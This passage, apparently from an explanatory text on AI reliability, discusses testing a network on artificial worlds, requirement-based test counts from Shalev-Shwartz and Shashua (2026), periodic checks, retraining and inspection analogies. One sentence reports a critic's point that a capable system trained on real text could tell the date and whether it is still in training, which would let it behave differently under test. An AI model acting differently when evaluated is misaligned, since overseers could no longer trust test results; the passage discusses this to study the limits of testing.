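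Another suggestion was to train a network on artificial worlds until it learned to abstain when uncertain. If the real world were a random draw from the same collection, testing the network in n worlds, each for as long as people planned to use it, could reduce the chance of failure to around 1/n. The critic replied that a competitive system would need real text, from which it would learn the date and whether it was still in training.

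### Checking and retraining

Independent tests do not depend on how a system was trained. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calculates how many such tests are enough. It describes what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements, each with its own cases, measure of error and acceptable level of error. A driving system might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards, so that driving well on ordinary roads cannot make up for hitting pedestrians.

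Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure failure by squaring the amount by which each error, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the acceptable level, and averaging the results. Their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 test cases to estimate, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, how much worse a finished system does on the whole collection of requirements than on those used in training. For an accuracy of 0.01, it needs about 350,000 requirements and 70 million cases, although dividing the cases better reduces the number of cases. The guarantee covers only the collection from which the testers draw. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and testers cannot draw a requirement that depends on a condition nobody has thought of.

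Repeated checks during use limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. If an undetected failure costs the gardener $200 a day, checking weekly instead of every 100 days cuts the maximum loss from $20,000 to $1,400. At the mine, a check helps only if it happens before the crew goes down.

Retraining on recent data lets a predictor follow gradual changes, and adjust to a switch once enough cases from after T have come in. But a retrained system is a new predictor without a record of its own. If developers replace it every 50 cases, no version can have more than 50 correct forecasts, so the rule of three can't give an upper bound on its error rate below about 6%, even if its predecessors made thousands of correct forecasts.

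Passing a check also doesn't rule out a later failure. A pump that passes inspection on morning 1,501 may still fail on morning 1,502. To schedule inspections sensibly, the owner needs to know how quickly the pump can deteriorate. If the bearing has 1 mm of metal to spare and loses at most 0.01 mm per start, it will last at least another 100 starts, and an inspection every 50 mornings leaves a comfortable margin. But that maximum wear rate comes from bearings already observed, and a bearing that starts to wear faster the day after an inspection could still fail before the next one.
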